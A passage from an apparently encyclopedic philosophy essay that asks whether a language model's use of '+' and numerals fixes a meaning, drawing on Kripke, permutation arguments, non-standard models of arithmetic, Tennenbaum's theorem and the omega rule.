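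Ginsborg's view amends dispositionalism, and some of the old problems come back. Nobody is disposed to regard any answer as appropriate when the numbers are too long to take in, so the attitude does not rule out a form of quaddition that differs from addition only for such numbers. People can also regard wrong answers as appropriate, as Smith does with "28", at least until she counts the marbles. The encyclopedia adds a general objection that even a pattern of uses that ought to occur can be interpreted in more than one way if we describe it without mentioning meaning. Ginsborg's view is also difficult to apply to a model. A model can output a statement that its answer is correct and assign that answer a high probability, but neither shows that it has the attitude Ginsborg has in mind, because she denies that purely dispositional terms can capture it.

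Non-reductionism is compatible with AI systems meaning something by their words, but it implies that no description of a model's weights, training data and outputs would explain what its "+" refers to unless the description already used semantic terms. If Boghossian is right that meaning does not supervene on other facts, a description without semantic terms would not even settle what "+" refers to, and two identical copies of a model could in principle differ in what they mean. We would have to interpret a model much as we interpret one another, by talking to it and seeing whether its answers make sense if we assume it means addition.

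Verheggen thinks that a non-reductionist can still discover necessary conditions for meaning. Building on Donald Davidson's work, she argues that a speaker must be aware that she could be mistaken, and that this awareness can come only from communicating with someone else about a shared world. The speaker does not have to mean what her community means. Failing this condition could rule out a model's meaning anything by "+", but meeting it could not show that the model's "+" refers to addition. Chatbots constantly exchange messages with people, so the harder question is whether they are aware that they could be mistaken. A model that checks a sum and replaces its first answer behaves as though it were, but a non-reductionist will not accept that this behaviour explains what the awareness consists in.

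## From the plus sign to the numbers

Suppose that a dispositionalist describes idealised dispositions that cover every finite sum, contain no mistakes and rightly take priority over the system's other dispositions. She can then rule out every version of quaddition, because each gives at least one answer that the system would not give. But the system answers with numerals, whereas addition is a function on numbers, and Kripke takes for granted which number each numeral denotes when he states dispositionalism. Without that assumption, even perfect answers may not determine what the numerals refer to, and therefore may not determine which function "+" refers to.

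### Swapping two and three

Imagine that "2" refers to the number three and "3" to the number two, while every other numeral, including "23", keeps its usual referent. If "+" still stood for addition, "2 + 2 = 4" would be false, because three plus three is six. But "+" may have a different referent too. Let s be the function that exchanges two and three and leaves all other numbers alone, and let "+" stand for the function ⊞:

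x ⊞ y = s(s(x) + s(y))

This function undoes the exchange, adds, and then exchanges again if the result is two or three.

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | one plus one is two | one ⊞ one is three |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | one plus two is three | one ⊞ three is two |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | two plus two is four | three ⊞ three is four |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | two plus three is five | three ⊞ two is five |

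Every sentence is true on both interpretations, and the same holds for all other sums. No answer the system would give, in any conditions, favours one interpretation over the other. Yet ⊞ is not addition, because it contains the triple ⟨3, 3, 4⟩ where addition contains ⟨3, 3, 6⟩.

Willard Van Orman Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that a speaker's behaviour leaves open what her words refer to. His example is a linguist who cannot tell whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Hilary Putnam later gave the argument a mathematical form. If one permutes the objects a language is about and reinterprets its words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. Words such as "even" and "less than" don't help fix reference, because an interpreter can reinterpret them along with "+".

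A dispositionalist might look at how the system counts. If it answers "3" when it sees three marbles, that seems to tie "3" to the number three. But an interpreter can adjust "the number of" as well, so that it pairs a group of three marbles with the number two, which is what "3" now refers to. Putnam treated any further link in the same way. If somebody proposes that causation fixes reference, he adds "causation fixes reference" to the sentences that need interpreting. Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, agree with critics who reply that causation itself is supposed to fix reference, whatever the sentence about it means. This may help with the word "marble", since marbles affect a camera. It does not help with "3", because numbers have no effects. (Naturalness might count against ⊞, if it applies to functions at all.)

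### Why structuralists do not mind

Structuralists accept the permutation argument but deny that it raises a problem. In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Paul Benacerraf considered two ways of identifying numbers with sets. John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all smaller numbers, so that three is {0, 1, 2}. Ernst Zermelo took each number to be the set containing only the one before it, so that three is {2}. One is therefore a member of three on the first account but not on the second, and nothing in arithmetic settles which account is right. On the view that Benacerraf founded, as Halbach and Horsten explain it in *Computational Structuralism* (2005), arithmetic is about a certain structure, whatever objects have that structure. Any objects can serve as the numbers if we can pair them one to one with von Neumann's numbers so that sums match sums and products match products.

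The swapped interpretation passes this test, and so do much stranger ones. In one, each numeral n refers to 2ⁿ and "+" refers to multiplication, so "3 + 4 = 7" means that 8 × 16 = 128, which is true. A structuralist can say that multiplication plays the role of addition here. Burgess's device, which can be interpreted as adding modulo 4 or multiplying modulo 5, is a finite case of the same kind.

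Quaddition does not have the same structure as addition. Adding 57 to 68 gives a different result from adding 58 to 68, but 68 quus 57 and 68 quus 58 are both 5. No relabelling of the numbers can remove that difference. The dispositionalist can therefore say that "+" refers to whatever plays the role of addition in a structure of the right kind, rather than to one particular set of triples. On this view, "5" is still a wrong answer to "68 + 57", which is what Kripke's problem required.

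### Numbers greater than every numeral

The structuralist reply works only if the system's arithmetic singles out one structure. Ludușan (2018), in *Determinacy of Reference, Schematic Theories, and Internal Categoricity*, says that philosophers have moved from asking what individual mathematical terms refer to towards asking what whole theories refer to.

A system that only answers sums does not need the word "number", so suppose it also accepts general statements. The usual starting point is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors, and they give rules for adding and multiplying one step at a time. For each property its language can express, there is also an induction axiom, which states that if zero has the property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number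 has it. The theory is first-order, which means that "every" and "some" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. A model of the theory is any collection of objects, with an interpretation of the symbols, that makes all the axioms true.

The ordinary numbers are the standard model of the axioms, but the axioms have other models too. Sheffield (2023), in *O Tennenbaum*, derives one from the compactness theorem, which guarantees that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of the set has one. The proof adds a new symbol c to the language and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on to the axioms. Any finite part of this larger set is true of the ordinary numbers if c stands for a large enough number. If the largest number c has to exceed is 1,000, for instance, c can be 1,001. The whole set therefore has a model, in which c is greater than every number with an ordinary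 numeral.

The axioms require many other elements like c. It has a successor and a predecessor, each of which has its own successor and predecessor, and so on, forming a chain that runs endlessly in both directions without reaching the ordinary numbers. The element 2c is infinitely far above c. Half of c, rounded down if necessary, is infinitely far below c but still greater than every ordinary number.

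Sums of ordinary numerals have the same answers in this model as in the standard one, so the perfect adder's dispositions fit equally well if "number" also applies to c and "+" refers to a larger function that also adds infinite elements. Button and Smith (2012) point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* that this differs from Kripke's problem. A quadder gives a false answer to some particular sum, whereas here no particular sum comes out differently. General statements need not differ either, because compactness still yields a model with an infinite c if we start from all the true sentences of arithmetic rather than from the axioms.

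Requiring every number to have a numeral does not by itself exclude the non-standard element c. Peano arithmetic can express the claim that every number has a numeral, and proves it, so in the non-standard model c also has a numeral, one of infinite length. Halbach and Horsten conclude that to exclude c in this way, we would already have to know which numerals are standard.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

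In 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum announced a result that seems to give the dispositionalist what she needs. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2024) states the result that the standard model is the only countable model of Peano arithmetic with computable operations. A model is countable if one can label its elements with ordinary numbers. Its addition is computable if a program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum.

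The proof uses the fact that no program can sort every program into two groups, with all those that stop and print 0 in one group and all those that stop and print 1 in the other. Programs that do something else can go in either group. If such a sorter existed, someone could write a program that ran the sorter on its own code, then printed 1 if it was put in the 0 group and 0 if it was put in the 1 group, so the sorter would have put it in the wrong group.

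We can match each program with a prime, the first program with 2, the second with 3, the third with 5 and so on. Peano arithmetic proves that for any k, some number is divisible by exactly those of the first k primes whose programs print 0 within k steps. In a non-standard model, k can be infinite, and then k steps are enough for every program that ever stops. So the model has an element d divisible by the primes of all programs that print 0 and by none of the primes of those that print 1. If a program could add in this model, it could test whether a prime p divides d. It would try one element after another, adding up p copies of each, until the total either equalled d or fell short of it by less than p. With this test it could sort all the programs into two groups, with those that print 0 in one and those that print 1 in the other, which no program can do.

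Halbach and Horsten use the theorem to explain how people manage to talk about the standard numbers. They say that numbers are things we can calculate with. If somebody who accepts the axioms can compute the sum of any two numbers, then her numbers have computable addition, and so they have the standard structure. She does not need the concept of finiteness or any views about sets of numbers. This would suit a dispositionalist, since the ability to compute any sum is the disposition she has been trying to secure.

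The mathematical definition of "computable" can't be used here because it presupposes the natural numbers. Halbach and Horsten rely instead on the everyday notion of a procedure, such as a procedure for identifying mushrooms. In arithmetic, such procedures operate on symbols. But if numbers and symbols are different things, we have to know that every number has a symbol, which brings back the problem of standard numerals. They therefore propose that the numbers in an intended model are symbols. Any system of notation will do if it satisfies the axioms and one can compute with it, so the Romans calculated within the same structure as we do. Halbach and Horsten do not apply their proposal to AI systems, but it fits a language model unusually well, because a model handles numbers only as numerals.

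Button and Smith reply that the argument assumes what it should explain. They compare it with an argument from an easier theorem, that a model is standard if each element has only finitely many others below it. Everyone learns to count backwards to zero, so one might argue that everyone's numbers are standard. This would not persuade anybody who doubts that we have a definite notion of "finite", because the theorem relies on that notion. Tennenbaum's theorem relies on it too, since a computable function is one whose values a program can find in finitely many steps. So does the everyday notion of a procedure. Our actual abilities extend only to fairly small numbers, and to go further we have to consider what we could do "in principle", which means in any finite number of steps.

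The idealisations in earlier accounts contain the same assumption, because "given enough time" means given any finite amount of time. Even "forever" can be ambiguous. Alexander Pruss considers two worlds, each with an endless list of equations, where one list has an equation that comes after all the equations in the other. One can describe this coherently by ordering the longer list like a non-standard model of arithmetic.

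Column addition does not remove the ambiguity. An adder who handles all 200 cases and always moves one place left has no component that counts columns, which was a reason to say that she adds rather than quadds. But without such a component, nothing restricts her procedure to numerals of finite length. Peano arithmetic proves that the column method works for numerals of every length, so the method is also correct in a model where some numerals have c digits.

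The dispositionalist might borrow the reply to Putnam and say that the system's ability to compute fixes the structure, however anyone interprets the word "compute". That would be a good reply if the system could actually compute every sum. But its physical abilities are limited, so she is relying on what it would do in infinitely many idealised cases. She has to say which cases those are, and the meaning of "all the finite ones" is what is in dispute.

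Button and Smith think that the doubt about whether arithmetic has a definite subject is confused in its simplest form, and they do not conclude that arithmetic lacks one. Anyone who states the doubt has to distinguish standard models from non-standard ones, and so must already understand the mathematics it calls into question. A more careful sceptic can direct the doubt only at people who believe in such models. The problem then becomes how anyone refers to abstract objects at all, which is not specific to Tennenbaum's theorem.

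### Warren and Waxman's challenge

Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, ask what could make arithmetic determinate. A sentence is determinately true, roughly, if it is true on every interpretation compatible with the meanings of its words. Arithmetic can be determinate in this sense even if its words don't pick out a single structure, since some non-standard models make exactly the same arithmetical sentences true as the standard model does.

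They require that any explanation give abstract objects such as numbers no essential part, and that it credit human beings with no causal powers beyond those of a computer. Vann McGee, whom they quote on the second constraint, applies it even to idealised people who never make mistakes and have unlimited time and patience.

Determinacy must come either from the world or from our practice, and the first constraint seems to rule out the world. If a computer could simulate our practice, it could also list all the arithmetical sentences to which that practice commits us. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any such list that is consistent and covers enough arithmetic will omit both some sentence and its negation. Adding axioms only produces a longer list with the same defect. So our practice seems to leave some sentences neither determinately true nor determinately false. Warren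 and Waxman consider this the best argument for indeterminacy but do not claim it is conclusive.

Nobody can reject the second constraint for a language model, because the model is a program and would still be one if it had unlimited memory and made no errors. The usual ways of idealising it therefore cannot answer the challenge.

Hartry Field appeals to the physical world to fix the meaning of "finite". If time has no end and no two moments are infinitely far apart, we could explain "finite" by comparison with sets of events that have a first and a last member and are spaced at least a second apart. Charles Parsons objects that if our mathematical concepts cannot exclude non-standard models, it is hard to see why our physical concepts should be able to. Field sympathises with the complaint that the meaning of "finite" should not depend on cosmology, but says he knows no other way to fix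 it.

Murzi and Topey appeal to dispositions instead. Zero is an ordinary number, and so is the successor of any ordinary number. If induction applied to the property of being an ordinary number, every number would have it and there could be no c. First-order induction does not exclude c, because the language of Peano arithmetic cannot express this property. But people seem disposed to apply their rules of reasoning to any new vocabulary they acquire. Murzi and Topey argue that this open-ended disposition, applied to the rules for "all" and "some", makes quantifiers over sets range over every set of numbers, which is enough to fix a single structure. Warren and Waxman report that critics doubted earlier proposals of this kind on the grounds that open-ended induction amounts to a fragment of the logic of sets, and so can hardly secure anything that the full logic does not.

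A researcher could look for the same disposition in a language model by defining a new predicate in the prompt and seeing whether the model applies induction to it. The test would show how the model treats predicates that somebody can define. The researcher can describe the property that would exclude c only by using "finite" or an equivalent word.

### Reasoning from infinitely many cases

David Hilbert's omega rule would settle the truth of every arithmetical sentence:

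From φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …, infer that φ(x) holds for every number x.

If we add this rule to Peano arithmetic, every true sentence of arithmetic follows. In 2016 Warren and Waxman accepted the common view that nobody could follow the rule without powers that no computer has, though they quoted Rudolf Carnap's opinion that there is "nothing to prevent the practical application of such a rule". Warren has since moved closer to Carnap. In *Infinite Reasoning* (2020), he argues that people can reason from infinitely many premises and perhaps already do. His book *Shadows of Syntax* (2020) adds the omega rule to an argument that arithmetic has only one structure.

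Pearce (2021), in *Jared Warren's "Infinite Reasoning"*, explains how this is supposed to be possible. You have probably never thought about the number 175,631, but on a dispositional account of belief, you already believed that it is odd, because you were disposed to agree if asked. On this account, you can have infinitely many beliefs at once. You can draw a conclusion from them without writing an infinitely long proof, just as a student can make a valid inference before learning to construct proofs. You also don't need powers that no computer has, because you don't have to be able to make every inference the rule allows.

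Pearce accepts these replies but doubts that infinite reasoning achieves anything new. We have infinitely many beliefs about odd numbers because we know a rule about the last digit, and we can reach the general conclusion from that rule by ordinary finite reasoning.

An infinitely fast machine would not help. Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, consider a computer that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the first step takes one minute and each later step takes half as long as the one before, it finishes in two minutes. Suppose it checks Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and finds no exception. Peano arithmetic could already prove each of those cases, and none of them rules out an infinite even number that is not the sum of two primes. To get from the cases to the conjecture, we need the omega rule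 or a strong form of induction, and either of these would secure determinacy without the machine.

Likewise, a system that had actually answered every finite sum would be no closer to settling what "number" refers to than one merely disposed to answer them. Warren and Waxman allow that people may have dispositions to accept a generalisation once they accept every instance of it. But they say that if those dispositions make the omega rule valid, we still need a detailed account of how.

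The omega rule requires a much stronger idealisation than long sums do. Adding two billion-digit numbers takes a long time, but the calculation ends, and an ideal adder with unlimited memory is still a computer. Suppose an ideal reasoner accepts a generalisation if and only if all its instances are true. She could tell whether any given program runs forever, because that means "it is still running after n steps" is true for every n. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the ideal reasoner is not a computer, even one with unlimited memory.

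Warren avoids this result by requiring only some of the inferences. But then a dispositionalist has to explain how the inferences a system can make fix the meaning of "every number" in those it cannot make. That is a finitude problem for general statements, and extra memory does not reduce it. Causation is also a difficulty, because in a finite system infinitely many beliefs can affect a conclusion only through the finite state that produces them, such as knowledge of the rule about last digits. The disposition to generalise may be actuality-grounded, but it is then grounded in the kind of finite rule that Pearce thinks is enough by itself.

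Povich (2024), in *The Symbolic Approach to the Omega Rule*, suggests that following the omega rule becomes less mysterious if we treat the rule as helping to give "…" its meaning. This may explain how finite people can use the rule, but a sceptic will still ask whether the dots cover only the ordinary numerals or also numerals with infinitely many digits.

Wesley Wrigley, writing in Griffiths and Paseau's *Focus on infinitary reasoning* (2022), examines another infinite procedure. If we trust Peano arithmetic, we can add the statement that it is consistent, then add that the enlarged theory is consistent, and continue through infinitely many stages. Consistency statements alone do not make every arithmetical truth provable. Solomon Feferman showed that adding a stronger principle at each stage instead eventually makes every arithmetical truth provable, if we make the right choices along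 the way. The principle is that if the previous theory can prove of each number that it has a property, then every number has that property. But at the infinite stages we have to recognise which numbers encode the right continuation, and Wrigley thinks it would be miraculous if human beings could do that.

### Proofs that a computer checks

AI systems also write formal proofs for a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A language model may need many attempts to find a proof, but the checker's result does not depend on how reliably the model reasons. The result also does not depend on what the symbols refer to, because the rules concern only how the symbols are arranged.

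General proofs can rule out interpretations of "+" that no list of sums rules out. In Peano arithmetic, x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for all x and y. A version of quaddition that departs from addition after a million digits breaks this law at that threshold, even if no sum that long fits in the model's context window. A system that relies on the law in its proofs therefore uses "+" in a way that does not fit quaddition, provided that "all" covers numbers of that size, which the sceptic will question next.

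Non-standard models obey this law and every other theorem of Peano arithmetic. This is harmless for most purposes. A proof that a program gives the right output for every number covers all the ordinary numbers anyone could enter, even if "number" also applies to other things. Some checkers use stronger theories, in which one can quantify over sets and prove that the numbers have only one structure. But as Halbach and Horsten point out, set theory also has non-standard models if it is consistent. The uniqueness proof is valid in those models too, but the numbers it concerns there include infinite ones.

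The notion of a proof does not supply the missing notion of finiteness. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and Warren and Waxman note that many people take facts about provability to be determinate for some such reason. But a proof checker assesses only the proofs it receives. The claim that *no* proof of a certain sentence exists is about all finite strings, so it already relies on the notion of finiteness.

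Suppose a system adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that some number encodes a proof, from the original axioms, that 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this causes no contradiction if Peano arithmetic is consistent. The checker will reject any purported proof of 0 = 1 from the original axioms, but it will accept every valid derivation from the new one. It follows the same rules whether "number" applies only to the standard numbers or also to infinite elements. In the first case, the new axiom is false. In the second, it can be true, because an infinite element may encode a "proof" of infinite length.
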